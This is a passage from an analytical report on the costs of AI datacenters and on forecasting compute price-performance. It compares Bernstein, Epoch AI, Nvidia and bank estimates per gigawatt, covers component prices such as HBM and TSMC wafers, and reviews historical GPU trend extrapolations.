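Epoch AI's figures for maintenance, staff, taxes, water and land add roughly $0.3 billion for a site of this size, bringing the total to about $8.9 billion a year. Electricity is only 6% of that. Bernstein's estimate for electricity is higher, at $1.3 billion, because it uses a price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and assumes that the site draws its full power all year. Even the higher estimate is small compared with the yearly cost of the racks.

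The Vera Rubin figure of $8.9 billion a year is for a gigawatt of facility power, which works out to $10.2 million a year per megawatt of IT power. The comparable annual cost is $8.5 million in Epoch AI's model of a GB200 site and $10.8 million in an earlier version of the model, which covered a smaller site with H100 servers.

#### How long the hardware lasts

How long the hardware lasts affects yearly cost far more than the price of electricity does. At a discount rate of about 8%, the Vera Rubin site would cost $12.8 billion a year if its hardware lasted three years and $7.6 billion if it lasted seven. That rate roughly reproduces Epoch AI's totals of $13 billion and $7 billion. Doubling the price of electricity would add $0.5 billion a year.

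According to Bernstein's research, Google depreciates its servers over six years, Amazon over five, Meta over four to five, and Microsoft over two to six. These periods are accounting choices and don't settle which lifespan is right, because a company can retire a machine earlier or keep it longer. Rising rents for Hopper chips suggest that owners have good reason to keep old hardware running during a shortage.

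#### Depreciation leaves out the cost of capital

Bernstein takes a simpler approach, dividing the whole $39.5 billion by six years to get $6.6 billion of depreciation a year. This treats buildings and chips as if they lasted equally long and leaves out any return on the money invested.

Bernstein also gives an hourly cost for each accelerator: $3.18 for Vera Rubin, $3.23 for Helios, $1.77 for the GB200, $1.29 for the TPU and $1.27 for Jalapeno. It assumes a five-year life for the accelerators, electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and 40% utilisation. All five figures can be reproduced to within a cent by spreading the cost of the racks evenly over five years and the cost of the facility over ten, then adding electricity at 40% of full power. This calculation includes no return on capital. With Epoch AI's recovery factors and running costs, a Vera Rubin GPU costs about $3.94 an hour.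 The higher figure is better to compare with rents, since an owner who charged $3.18 would recover the cost of the equipment and electricity but earn nothing on the investment.

### Dividing by computing capacity

The site's 3,557 racks provide 4.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s in dense 8-bit arithmetic, or 113 billion FLOP/s per dollar of capital cost. They provide about 510 billion FLOP/s per dollar of yearly cost, again just over 1.9 times the figure for a GB200 site.

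Since datacenter costs usually come as a cost per gigawatt, it helps to rewrite the division in terms of power:

FLOP/s per dollar = FLOP/s per watt ÷ dollars per watt

Price-performance is the site's computing capacity per watt divided by its cost per watt, provided both use the same measure of power. Vera Rubin provides 5.7 trillion FLOP/s per watt of rack power but 4.5 trillion per watt of facility power. Dividing the first figure by a cost of $39.5 per watt of facility power would overstate price-performance by 28%.

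| | GB200 | Vera Rubin | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion FLOP/s per watt of facility power | 2.13 | 4.48 | 2.10x |
| Capital cost per watt of facility power | $36.5 | $39.5 | 1.08x |
| Billion FLOP/s per dollar | 58 | 113 | 1.94x |

On these figures, all of the improvement came from energy efficiency, and a higher cost per watt offset a small part of it. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports a similar pattern in tests of delivered speed. Early Vera Rubin racks running DeepSeek R1, an openly available language model, delivered 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the GB200 and 5 times the performance per dollar. The ratio of these two gains implies that cost per megawatt rose 8%, the same as in Bernstein's model.

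#### Why the facility gets cheaper only through efficiency

Builders size transformers, generators and chillers according to how much power the datacenter draws, so a faster chip that draws the same power needs the same building. The facility's cost per unit of computing is therefore its cost per watt divided by the computing per watt, and the electricity cost is calculated the same way. If construction and electricity prices don't change, both costs per unit of computing can fall only if computing per watt rises.

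Between the GB200 and Vera Rubin, the facility's cost per petaFLOP/s fell from about $5,600 to $2,800, and the yearly electricity bill per petaFLOP/s fell from about $240 to $115. Eliminating all cooling and electrical losses would also help, but only a little, because Bernstein's site could then power just 15% more racks.

Racks can also get cheaper in other ways, such as through cheaper memory or thinner profit margins, but the cost of the facility limits how much this can improve price-performance. If Vera Rubin racks were free, the site would still cost $12.7 billion, and price-performance would be 3.1 times as high as it is now. At 1.4x a year, that gain would take less than three and a half years. Sustaining that rate for longer would therefore require better energy efficiency or much cheaper buildings.

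Price-performance growth also depends on whether the cost per watt is stable. Epoch AI finds that the cost of AI chips per watt has stayed almost flat, and it uses the same cost per watt for every site in its database. If the cost of the whole site per watt were also flat, price-performance would grow at the same rate as efficiency.

In NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive Jensen Huang said the cost of a gigawatt had risen from about $30 billion five years earlier to $60 billion, which is very different from Epoch AI's flat trend. That rise is 15% a year and would cancel half of the efficiency gains made over the same period. Huang's figures are round numbers and may not cover the same items at both dates. Bernstein's 8% rise is closer to Epoch AI's trend, though it compares only two generations.

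### Why published costs per gigawatt differ

Recent estimates of the cost of a gigawatt of datacenter capacity run from about $30 billion to $60 billion. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated $30.7 billion for a site in Abilene, according to IT之家's *彭博行业研究分析AI数据中心成本* (2026). Bernstein's first estimate, for the GB200, was $35 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts a 1 GW campus at about $41 billion.

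| Estimate | $ billion per gigawatt | What the gigawatt covers | Computing equipment ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2026 | about 30 | Facility power | about 20 |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, 2026 | 30.7 | Abilene site | 18.2 |
| Bernstein, 2025 (GB200) | 35 | Facility power | about 20 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 38 | IT power | 26 |
| Bernstein, October 2026 (Vera Rubin) | 39.5 | Facility power | 26.8 |
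| Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026 | 41 | Campus | about 27 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 44 | Server power | 30 |
| Nvidia, 2026 (Vera Rubin) | 60 | Datacenter | 40 (Nvidia's products only) |

#### Whose power

Epoch AI's three figures describe nearly the same costs. According to Epoch AI, servers draw 1.53 times as much power as their GPUs, all IT equipment draws 1.14 times as much as the servers, and the facility can draw 1.4 times as much as the IT equipment. A gigawatt of GPUs therefore needs a 2.44-gigawatt facility. Dividing $44 billion per gigawatt of server power by 1.14 gives about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, and dividing that by a typical facility overhead of 1.3 gives about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power.

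The same conversion raises Bernstein's $39.5 billion per gigawatt of facility power to $45 billion per gigawatt of IT power, or $50 billion per gigawatt of rack power. The difference between facility and rack power could therefore account for half of the gap between Bernstein's and Nvidia's figures, but Huang did not specify which measure of power his $60 billion refers to.

#### Which items

Most of the other differences are in computing equipment. Bloomberg Intelligence puts chips and servers at $17.1 billion and networking and cabling at $1.07 billion, while Bernstein puts all of these at $26.8 billion for its Vera Rubin site. The rest of Bloomberg's $30.7 billion total is $12.5 billion, almost the same as Bernstein's $12.7 billion for the facility. However, the ten items in Bloomberg's breakdown add up to only $29.1 billion, so the breakdown is not fully reliable. Van Nieuwerburgh attributes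 about a third of the cost, or nearly $14 billion, to real estate and power infrastructure.

Similar totals can also hide changes in the parts. Bernstein's estimate for a GB200 site rose only from $35 billion in 2025 to $36.5 billion in October 2026. Over that time, its estimate for a rack rose from $3.4 million to $4.13 million, while that for the rest of the site fell from about $15 billion to $12 billion. A forecaster who projects each part separately should therefore take all the estimates from the same version of a model.

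Some per-gigawatt figures cover only one supplier's potential sales, not the full cost of a site. In 2025, Broadcom and AMD put the business they could compete for at $15–20 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia's $40 billion is its "revenue opportunity" from a gigawatt of Vera Rubin. It includes GPUs, CPUs, networking and chips from Nvidia's partnership with Groq, which specialises in producing tokens very quickly. Huang said on the same call that most datacenters would use only Vera Rubin racks, without the Groq chips, so Nvidia's revenue from a typical site should be less than $40 billion per gigawatt.

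#### Which chips

In NVIDIA's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Huang said a gigawatt of datacenter capacity costs $50–60 billion, of which Nvidia would receive about $35 billion. Bernstein suggested at the time that Nvidia was looking ahead to more expensive generations of GPUs. Nvidia's later figures support that explanation. In August 2026, it gave its revenue per gigawatt as $18 billion for Hopper, $25 billion for Blackwell and $40 billion for Vera Rubin, so $35 billion was far too high for the Blackwell racks on sale at the time of the call. The choice of chips matters less when estimates cover the same items and measure power the same way. Bernstein's estimates for five systems, made on that basis, differ by just $4.9 billion per gigawatt.

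Bernstein's $39.5 billion is a better starting point for forecasting price-performance than Nvidia's $60 billion, because Bernstein's cost and computing capacity describe the same racks and the same gigawatt. Dividing Bernstein's computing capacity by Nvidia's cost would give 75 billion FLOP/s per dollar instead of 113 billion, an error equal to about 15 months of progress at 1.4x a year.

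## Projecting the cost components several years ahead

A component forecast replaces every price in today's breakdown with the price expected in the target year, and every quantity with the amount that year's hardware will need. Contracts and price notices supply some of these numbers for 2027, but most of the numbers for 2029 are guesses. The table shows how far ahead evidence is available for the main parts of Bernstein's Vera Rubin site.

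| Component | Share of site cost | Best evidence about its future price | Where the evidence runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs (logic chips and packaging) | 36% | Manufacturers' price notices | End of 2027 |
| HBM | 6% | Yearly supply contracts | End of 2027 |
| Other memory and flash storage | 10% | Quarterly contracts, then analysts' forecasts | A few months for contracts, about a year for forecasts |
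| Networking | 11% | Designs of announced systems | The last announced system |
| Land, buildings, power and cooling equipment | 32% | Construction contracts | Completion of sites already under way |

The remaining 5% is CPUs, power supplies and cooling inside the racks. Electricity prices and interest rates affect the yearly cost of a site but not its capital cost. Every price in the table includes suppliers' profit margins.

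### Logic chips and packaging

The cost of making a GPU depends on the price of a processed wafer (the silicon disc that manufacturers cut into chips), how many of the chips work, and the packaging that joins them to their memory. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, sets its prices about a year ahead. TechNews' *傳台積電 2027 年調漲晶圓代工價格！先進、成熟製程最高漲 10%* (2026) reports that by July 2026 TSMC had agreed price increases for 2027 with its customers, to cover rising costs for materials, equipment and overseas factories. Shilov's *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (2026) puts the basic increase for advanced chips at 5–10%, with a further 10–15% for customers who want more high-performance chips than they first ordered.

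Later reports gave higher figures. Taiwanese chip designers had begun to receive notices of price increases by November. TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) put the maximum increase at 20% from the first quarter of 2027, though that figure may cover other manufacturers too. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* reports that TSMC was also considering raising the price of CoWoS, the packaging process that joins processors to HBM, by up to 20%, though TSMC had not confirmed this.

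The effect of a TSMC price rise on a datacenter's cost depends on how Nvidia sets its prices. At the 70% margin in Bernstein's model, a $55,000 GPU costs about $16,500 to make, so a 20% rise in that whole cost would add $3,300 per GPU. If Nvidia passed on only the extra $3,300, the cost of a Vera Rubin site would rise by 2%, from $39.5 billion to $40.3 billion per gigawatt. If Nvidia kept the same percentage margin, it would rise by 7%, to $42.3 billion. The forecaster's assumption about Nvidia's pricing therefore matters more than whether TSMC raises prices by 10% or 20%.

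### Memory

Memory and flash storage make up about 16% of the site's cost, and their prices are very unstable. The price of NAND, the memory in flash drives, rose roughly elevenfold between April 2023 and May 2026, according to Bernstein figures that 卜 reports.

HBM prices are easier to know in advance because customers agree on volumes and prices for a whole year, while the price of ordinary memory (DRAM) changes every quarter. *내년 HBM4 가격 두 배 전망⋯범용 D램·낸드는 고점* (권, 2026) reports that SK Hynix and Samsung, two of the three companies that make HBM, both told investors after the third quarter of 2026 that they had finished negotiating prices for 2027. No such contracts cover the whole market for 2028, so a forecaster has to estimate that year's prices from the factors that drive them.

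One of those forces is the price of ordinary DRAM. Manufacturers can use much of the same production capacity for ordinary DRAM or HBM, so they will make HBM only if it is about as profitable. *SK Hynix's HBM paradox* (Li, 2026) describes how the surge in ordinary memory prices strengthened SK Hynix's position in negotiations over HBM4, the generation used in Vera Rubin. *HBM prices set to double in 2027* (Han, 2026) also cites demand from Nvidia, the higher production cost of HBM4, and long-term agreements that tie up a growing share of DRAM capacity.

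The next table compares prices and forecasts from 2026. Tom's Hardware reports the SemiAnalysis estimate. The SK Hynix price is from 박's *HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다* (2026), which attributes it to conversations that analysts at the investment bank Cantor had at an industry event in August. Samsung's offer and the HBM3E price are from 快科技's *三星HBM4报价超前代3倍* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Memory | What the figure describes | Dollars per gigabyte |
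|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | DRAM for CPUs | Nvidia's purchase price, estimated by SemiAnalysis | 8.00 |
| June | DRAM for CPUs | Bernstein's assumption | 14.85 |
| October | DRAM for CPUs | Bernstein's assumption | 16.45 |
| June | HBM4 | Current price, according to Bernstein | 16.60 |
| June | HBM4 | Bernstein's forecast for 2027 | 48.00 |
| August | HBM4 | SK Hynix's 2027 price for Nvidia | 32.00 |
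| October | HBM4 | Samsung's offer for 2027 | 32.00 |
| October | HBM4 | Bernstein's revised assumption | 30.60 |
| October | HBM3E | Current price | 12.00 |

HBM4 is therefore likely to cost Nvidia about twice as much in 2027 as it did in mid-2026. Forecasts made only months before the contracts differed widely. Bernstein expected $48 per gigabyte, while market rumours of a large discount from SK Hynix to Nvidia implied a price in the low $20s.

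The average price of HBM will rise faster than the price of HBM4. TrendForce, a market research firm, forecasts a 121% increase in the average for 2027, but part of that comes from customers switching from HBM3E to the more expensive HBM4. A forecaster who applied the 121% to the memory in a Vera Rubin rack would count that switch as a price rise. Prices also vary by customer. According to Cantor's contacts, SK Hynix charges Broadcom $36 per gigabyte and AMD $40, which is 25% more than Nvidia pays for the same generation of memory.

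The amount of memory in future systems is also uncertain. In October 2026, Nvidia was still reconsidering the memory for Rubin Ultra, its next accelerator after Rubin. *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia* (Wang, 2026) reports that the two suppliers aimed to start volume shipments of HBM4 with eight layers of memory chips in the second quarter of 2027. An eight-layer stack holds a third less than a twelve-layer stack of the same chips. Cantor's contacts said Nvidia preferred the smaller stacks because HBM was scarce and they would let the company keep shipping about 15 million GPUs. A shortage can leave an accelerator's price unchanged but reduce the memory the buyer gets, which a measure based on FLOP/s would not capture.

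Forecasts for ordinary memory extend a little further ahead, but they conflict. TrendForce expects NAND prices to start falling in the second half of 2027. Cantor's contacts saw no clear sign of weaker demand, and some thought demand for memory would grow 5–10 percentage points faster than supply for a long time. Doubling every memory and storage price in Bernstein's model would add $6.4 billion per gigawatt to the cost of the site, which would cancel about five months of progress at 1.4x a year.

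### Networking

Networking costs depend mainly on how many links each accelerator has, how many switches connect them, and whether the links use copper or optical fibre. AMD's Helios has up to three network interfaces per GPU, and each additional interface requires more switch capacity and optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light. OpenAI's Jalapeno uses about ten switch chips and more copper than optics. According to 东方财富网's account of Bernstein's model, Jalapeno's copper cables cost $194,000 and its transceivers $109,000.

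There is no list of parts to price for a system that nobody has announced. Even for existing systems, Bernstein had to rely on industry sources and its own modelling for some of Google's and OpenAI's network prices.

A simpler approach is to assume that networking will keep a similar share of the rack's cost. In Bernstein's figures, networking makes up 16% of the cost for Vera Rubin and Jalapeno and 20% for Helios and Google's TPU v7, despite their different designs. Raising Vera Rubin's share from 16% to 20%, with everything else unchanged, would add about 4% to the cost of the site. The similar shares give some support for this method, but all four systems are from about the same time.

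### Buildings, power equipment and electricity

The price of a facility depends on labour, land and the electrical and cooling equipment that its power rating requires. No single piece of equipment dominates the cost. Reuters' *Data center spending to more than double to $2.1 trillion by 2028* (2026) reports Bank of America estimates of $0.1 million to $1.1 million per megawatt for most items, such as generators, chillers and switchgear.

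Construction contracts fix much of the cost of a site that is already being built, so evidence about that cost stays valid until the project is finished. For later sites, a forecaster might assume that construction costs rise with general inflation and so stay constant in inflation-adjusted dollars. A small annual change would matter less than the uncertainty in the starting estimate. Bernstein's estimate for the facility fell from $15 billion to $12.7 billion per gigawatt in four months. The facility is about a third of the total cost of a site, so a 20% error in the facility's cost changes the total by about 6%.

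Costs can also move between the facility and the racks. Bernstein estimates that the cooling equipment inside a Vera Rubin rack costs $102,000, twice as much as in a GB200 rack. A forecaster who projected building costs separately from rack costs could miss that increase or count it twice.

Electricity affects yearly costs, and an owner can fix part of the price with a long-term supply contract. Electricity adds to the capital cost only if the owner pays for new power plants. Goldman Sachs assumes new power costs $2,500 per kilowatt, or $2.5 billion per gigawatt, which would add about 6% to the cost of Bernstein's site.

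### Financing

Interest rates and investors' required returns set the discount rate in the capital recovery factor. Raising that rate from 8% to 11% would lift the yearly charge for equipment with a five-year life from 25.0% to 27.1% of its price, an increase of 8%. The charge for a building that lasts 15 years would rise from 11.7% to 13.9%, an increase of 19%, because the owner's money is tied up for longer.

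Borrowing terms matter more now that the largest technology companies can no longer pay for everything from their own cash. Van Nieuwerburgh finds that the combined yearly capital spending of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to over $400 billion in 2025. Projections for 2026 exceed $800 billion, which would be more than their combined operating cash flow for the first time. The companies are turning to leases, joint ventures and several kinds of debt, and lenders take on the risk that the hardware will become obsolete before the borrower has paid for it.

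A signed loan or lease shows one site's financing cost until the agreement ends, but it is weak evidence of the terms for a site that starts construction in 2030. A forecast of capital cost can leave out financing, but a forecast of yearly cost needs at least two discount rates to show how much the result depends on the rate.

### Suppliers' margins

A supplier's margin depends on how scarce its product is and how good the alternatives are. Nvidia reports its margin every quarter, but past margins don't determine its margin in 2029. If the margin fell, hardware would become cheaper for buyers even if the technology didn't improve.

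The main clues are forecasts of demand, which differ widely. In June 2026, analysts on average expected capital spending by large cloud companies and neoclouds to grow 69% in 2026 and only 13% in 2027, according to 卜. BofA expects global datacenter spending to rise from $1 trillion in 2026 to $2.1 trillion in 2028, or 45% a year. The two forecasts cover different groups of companies, but growth of 13% could let supply catch up and push margins down, while growth of 45% a year could keep hardware scarce until 2028.

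Margins also determine who bears the risk of rising component prices. Bernstein expects Nvidia to pass higher HBM costs on to customers with a markup of about 10%. Nvidia might also ship racks with less DRAM as standard and let customers add more later at the market price. The quoted rack price would then cover less of what a working system needs.

### Holding everything constant

Forecasters can deal with missing evidence by assuming that nothing changes. Goldman Sachs estimates that companies will spend about $7.6 trillion on AI computing, datacenters and power between 2026 and 2031. For every year, it uses the Nvidia Rubin's price of $80,500 per GPU, including the GPU's share of the server, and its power of 3,000 watts. It also assumes a PUE of 1.2 and a datacenter cost of $15 million per megawatt.

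These inputs imply a cost of roughly $35–37 billion per gigawatt of facility power, excluding new power plants, which is fairly close to Bernstein's $39.5 billion. The assumption is reasonable for forecasting spending, since very different systems cost similar amounts per gigawatt, but not for forecasting price-performance, because under it a dollar buys exactly as much computing in 2031 as in 2026. Converting Goldman Sachs's spending figures into computing capacity therefore requires a rate of improvement from another source.

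### How an estimate changed in four months

Bernstein's two 2026 estimates for the same Vera Rubin rack are a useful test of component costing. Bernstein put the rack at $9.1 million on 8 June and $7.52 million on 5 October, a fall of 17%. Its estimate for a whole site fell from $47.3 billion to $39.5 billion per gigawatt. The hardware had not changed, and Nvidia had announced its main specifications before the first estimate.

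The table below separates the causes. The split between the two storage rows comes from multiplying the capacities Bernstein removed by its June price of $0.37 per gigabyte. The rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Cause | Change per rack ($ million) | Change per gigawatt ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Lower price for HBM4 | −0.39 | −1.4 |
| Less flash storage inside the rack | −0.60 | −2.1 |
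| External storage left out of the count | −0.44 | −1.6 |
| Higher price for DRAM | +0.09 | +0.3 |
| Networking | −0.10 | −0.4 |
| Cooling, power supplies and other parts | −0.12 | −0.4 |
| Land, buildings and equipment outside the racks | | −2.3 |
| **Total** | **−1.58** | **−7.8** |

#### Prices

Bernstein cut its HBM4 price estimate from $48 per gigabyte in June to $30.60 in October, before Nvidia's markup. The markup stayed at 10%, which brings the June figure to about $53. Bernstein had expected the profit margin on HBM to rise to match the margin on ordinary DRAM. By October it was less confident of that, and its supply-chain contacts were reporting lower prices.

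If Nvidia pays SK Hynix $32 per gigabyte in 2027, Bernstein's June estimate was 50% too high and its October revision 4% too low. The revision also raised the DRAM price, so the net effect of the new memory prices was only $0.3 million per rack, less than a fifth of the total fall.

#### Quantities and scope

Storage accounts for two-thirds of the fall. In June, Bernstein assumed 2.2 petabytes of flash storage inside the rack and counted another 1.2 petabytes in external storage systems. In October, it assumed 0.576 petabytes inside the rack and left out external storage.

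The smaller amount of storage inside the rack is a correction to the estimate. Excluding external storage changes the definition of the rack's cost, and a customer who needs that storage still has to buy it. Without the change of definition, the rack's cost would have fallen by 13% instead of 17%. A forecaster who saw only the two totals could easily have mistaken the whole difference for falling prices.

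#### The size of the error

At 1.4x a year, a fall from $47.3 billion to $39.5 billion equals a little over half a year of progress. The October figure is also an estimate, so the comparison shows how much a careful estimate can change, but not how far either figure is from the true cost.

A more detailed estimate is not necessarily more accurate. In June, Bernstein argued that a widely reported price of about $8 million per rack was far too low because it relied on outdated memory prices. Zafar's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million* compares that estimate with Morgan Stanley's $7.8 million. Four months later, Bernstein's estimate was below both the widely reported price and Morgan Stanley's figure, and within the $7–8 million range circulating among suppliers.

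The estimated improvement between generations changed less than the cost estimate for Vera Rubin, because Bernstein also reduced its estimate for a Blackwell site, from $40.5 billion to $36.5 billion. Computing capacity per dollar rose by a factor of 1.79 from Blackwell to Vera Rubin on the June figures and by a factor of 1.94 on the October figures. These differ by 8%, while the cost estimate for Vera Rubin changed by 20%. Some errors affect both generations, so they cancel out when a forecaster compares the two within one version of the model.

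### Cost per gigawatt against efficiency gains

In most recent estimates, the cost of a gigawatt of datacenter capacity rises as new hardware arrives. Bernstein's first estimate, in November 2025, was $35 billion for a site with GB200 racks, and its October 2026 estimate for Vera Rubin is 13% higher. In June, Bernstein expected the cost to keep rising with future generations.

BofA's estimate is higher still, at $49 billion per gigawatt. Neoclouds pay about $57 billion. Computing equipment makes up $38.2 billion (78%) of the $49 billion, including $31.4 billion for servers and $4.8 billion for networking. Bernstein puts computing equipment at $26.8 billion, and this gap explains the whole difference between the two totals. BofA's figure for the rest of the site, about $10.8 billion, is lower than Bernstein's $12.7 billion. The banks may be counting different equipment or measuring power differently.

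Price-performance improves if computing per watt rises faster than cost per watt, even when the cost per gigawatt goes up. From the GB200 to Vera Rubin, computing per watt of facility power rose 2.10x. The table shows how much of that gain remains under three assumptions about cost, treating the two generations as two years apart.

| Cost per gigawatt, GB200 to Vera Rubin | Rise in cost | Gain in price-performance | Gain per year |
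|---|---|---|---|
| $36.5 billion to $39.5 billion (Bernstein, October) | 8% | 1.94x | 1.39x |
| $40.5 billion to $47.3 billion (Bernstein, June) | 17% | 1.79x | 1.34x |
| $36.5 billion to $49 billion (Bernstein, then BofA) | 34% | 1.56x | 1.25x |

The last row is a pessimistic case because it compares estimates from different banks, which probably differ in what they count. Even in that case, higher costs would cancel only about two-fifths of the efficiency gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

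The assumption about cost matters more over longer periods. If efficiency kept improving at 1.45x a year, the rate between these two generations, and the cost of a gigawatt stayed flat, price-performance would rise 6.4-fold in five years. It would rise 4.4-fold if the cost grew 8% a year, and 3.2-fold if it grew 15% a year, the rate implied by Huang's figures of $30 billion and $60 billion. Contracts and price notices cover only the first year or so, which is too short a period to show which of these growth rates is right.

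### A forecast from transistor size

Physical limits are another kind of evidence, and unlike contracts, they do not expire. In 2022, Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, by Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, tried to predict the speed of future GPUs from the size of their transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip. Their model uses data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021.

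They started with 21 features of GPUs and kept two. The first is the number of cores, the units that do calculations in parallel. The second is the process size, a manufacturer's label in nanometres that roughly tracks the size of the transistors. Together, these explain 95% of the variation in speed across the dataset on a logarithmic scale:

log10(FLOP/s) = 10.0674 + 0.9186 × log10(cores) − 0.3970 × log10(process size)

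Two more equations describe how the features changed over time:

log10(cores) = −221.6495 + 0.1113 × year

log10(process size) = 128.8780 − 0.0633 × year

The number of cores grew about 29% a year and process size shrank about 14% a year. With both rates in the first equation, speed grows 1.34x a year, and about 80% of that growth comes from additional cores. The two causes are linked, because smaller transistors make room for more cores. The year of release explains only 41% of the variation in core counts.

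#### Where the model stops

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu then added two limits. First, transistors shrink along the trend only until they reach a minimum size, which the model draws at random from a distribution with a median of 1.5 nanometres and almost nothing below 0.7, which is close to the width of a silicon atom. Second, once transistors stop shrinking, designers can still add cores by using fewer transistors for each one, but only until the cores become too simple to work well. GPUs in the dataset had at least 600,000 transistors per core, and those used for machine learning had at least 2.4 million.

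To predict the fastest GPUs instead of typical ones, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu fitted the trends to the leading edge of the data and ran the model 1,000 times with different limits. In the model, growth slows when transistors stop shrinking (median date 2030) and ends when designers can add no more cores (median date 2033). Most runs reached the plateau between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s. A version for typical GPUs, whose speed had been growing faster, reached a higher plateau between 2032 and 2044. They trusted that version less because both kinds of GPU should face the same physical limit.

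#### Comparison with current chips

The predicted plateau is for 32-bit arithmetic and excludes tensor cores, the parts of a GPU that multiply matrices. Nvidia rates a Rubin GPU at about 1.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s on this measure, so it has just entered the predicted range. The predicted dates for the plateau are still in the future, and current chips do not contradict the forecast.

For AI, however, that measure leaves out most of the hardware's speed. The same GPU does 1.75 × 10^16 FLOP/s in dense 8-bit arithmetic on its tensor cores, more than 100 times its 32-bit rating and 17 times the top of the predicted range. A ceiling for AI computing taken from the model in 2022 would have been far too low within four years, even though the model's prediction for 32-bit arithmetic still holds.

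The model also leaves out 3D chip stacking and has no separate limit for heat. It assumes that GPUs stay about the same size, but a Rubin GPU combines two large processor chips in one package. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu argued that larger GPUs would be faster but no better value. That is a fair point about price-performance, but it makes the plateau in speed per GPU harder to interpret.

#### The missing price

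The model predicts a GPU's speed but not its price. The article converts the predicted speed into operations per dollar, assuming constant prices and three years of use, and gives a range of 10^22 to 10^23. But that range is the total number of operations one such GPU could perform in three years, which still has to be divided by the GPU's price. At $10,000 per GPU, the range would be 10^18 to 10^19 operations per dollar.

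Hobbhahn and Besiroglu originally wanted to forecast FLOP/s per dollar. One of them told a reader online that they settled for FLOP/s alone because they found it hard to estimate how prices would develop.

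## Extrapolating the historical trend and its error range

Trend extrapolation avoids the difficulty that stopped Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, because it needs no separate forecast of prices. The method has four steps:

1. Assemble dated price-performance figures that share one definition of speed and price.
2. Choose the window, the stretch of years to learn from.
3. Fit the line and read off the yearly growth factor, g.
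4. Extend the line and attach an error range.

Researchers often report the slope as a doubling time. If price-performance doubles every T years, it grows by a factor of g = 2^(1/T) each year, so a doubling time of 2.5 years means growth of 1.32x a year.

For a 2022 study, Epoch AI merged two older lists of 223 and 413 GPUs and removed the duplicates. It dropped GPUs from before 2006 because it could not check their speed ratings. It also removed the 16-bit ratings of 20 GPUs, which were about one-sixtieth of the same chips' 32-bit ratings and looked like mistakes. The final dataset had 470 GPUs.

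### Measured growth rates for chips

All the long data series are for chips, not datacenters. The table shows growth in peak speed per dollar for the main series. The yearly rates in the first five rows were calculated from published doubling times.

| Series | Data | Speed measured | Growth per year | Interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022, all GPUs | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 33% | 29–36% (95%) |
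| Same study, GPUs used in machine learning | 26 GPUs | 32-bit | 40% | 25–57% (95%) |
| Same study, best-value GPU of each month | 57 GPUs | 32-bit | 26% | 22–31% (95%) |
| Same study, GPUs with a 16-bit rating | 91 GPUs | 16-bit | 35% | 21–51% (95%) |
| Epoch AI, 2023, machine-learning chips | 33 chips | 32-bit | 39% | 27–54% (90%) |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | 68 Nvidia datacenter GPUs, 2007–2025 | 32-bit, dense | 31% | – |
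| Same study | Same GPUs | 16-bit, dense | 41% | – |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 chips weighted by spending, 2023–2025 | Speed × bits | 49% | 36–66% (90%) |

The 2023 figure comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), which uses inflation-adjusted launch prices where they exist. For chips available only to rent, such as Google's TPUs, it estimates a price from the cloud rental price, assuming the provider makes a 40% profit margin.

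The 2026 figures for Nvidia come from *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), which covers 102 datacenter GPUs but has launch prices for only 68 of them. Even those prices are uncertain, because Nvidia rarely announces a price for its best chips and large customers negotiate their own. The prices are also in nominal dollars. US inflation was about 2.5% a year over the period, so the 41% would be about 44% in constant dollars.

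#### Why the rates differ

The estimates differ mostly because they use different number formats. For 32-bit arithmetic, the growth rates are nearly the same even across very different sets of chips. Performance per dollar improved 33% a year for Epoch AI's 470 GPUs of all kinds and 31% a year for Nvidia's datacenter GPUs. Del Sozzo and colleagues also cite an estimate by Martin Baily and colleagues that the cost of a unit of speed falls about 24% a year, equivalent to a 32% yearly gain in performance per dollar.

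The 16-bit rate for Nvidia's GPUs is higher because it includes the speedup from adding 16-bit hardware. The chips had none before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues use the 32-bit rating for those years. Nvidia then added 16-bit arithmetic, and in 2017 it added tensor cores. Together these raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold, which equals about 14% a year over the 18 years of the series.

Epoch AI tracks tensor cores separately from the older units and finds that 16-bit performance per dollar grows by only 30% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that the two kinds of unit compete for space on the same chip, so a fair series should follow whichever is faster. Such a series correctly describes what buyers received, but its higher growth rate will continue only if another improvement as large as tensor cores comes along. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the trend will continue at its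 past pace, because the gains from shorter number formats and multi-chip packages are short-term and may soon run out.

The measured trend also depends on which chips are included. GPUs used in machine learning improved faster than GPUs in general, though the intervals are so wide that the difference could be chance. Epoch AI suggests that AI labs moved to better GPUs as their budgets grew, which would raise the measured rate even if the hardware on sale had improved no faster than before. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that performance per dollar improved two to three percentage points a year more slowly for Nvidia's fastest GPU of each year than for its datacenter GPUs as a whole. Launch prices of the fastest GPUs rose 23% a year, against 15% for the wider group.

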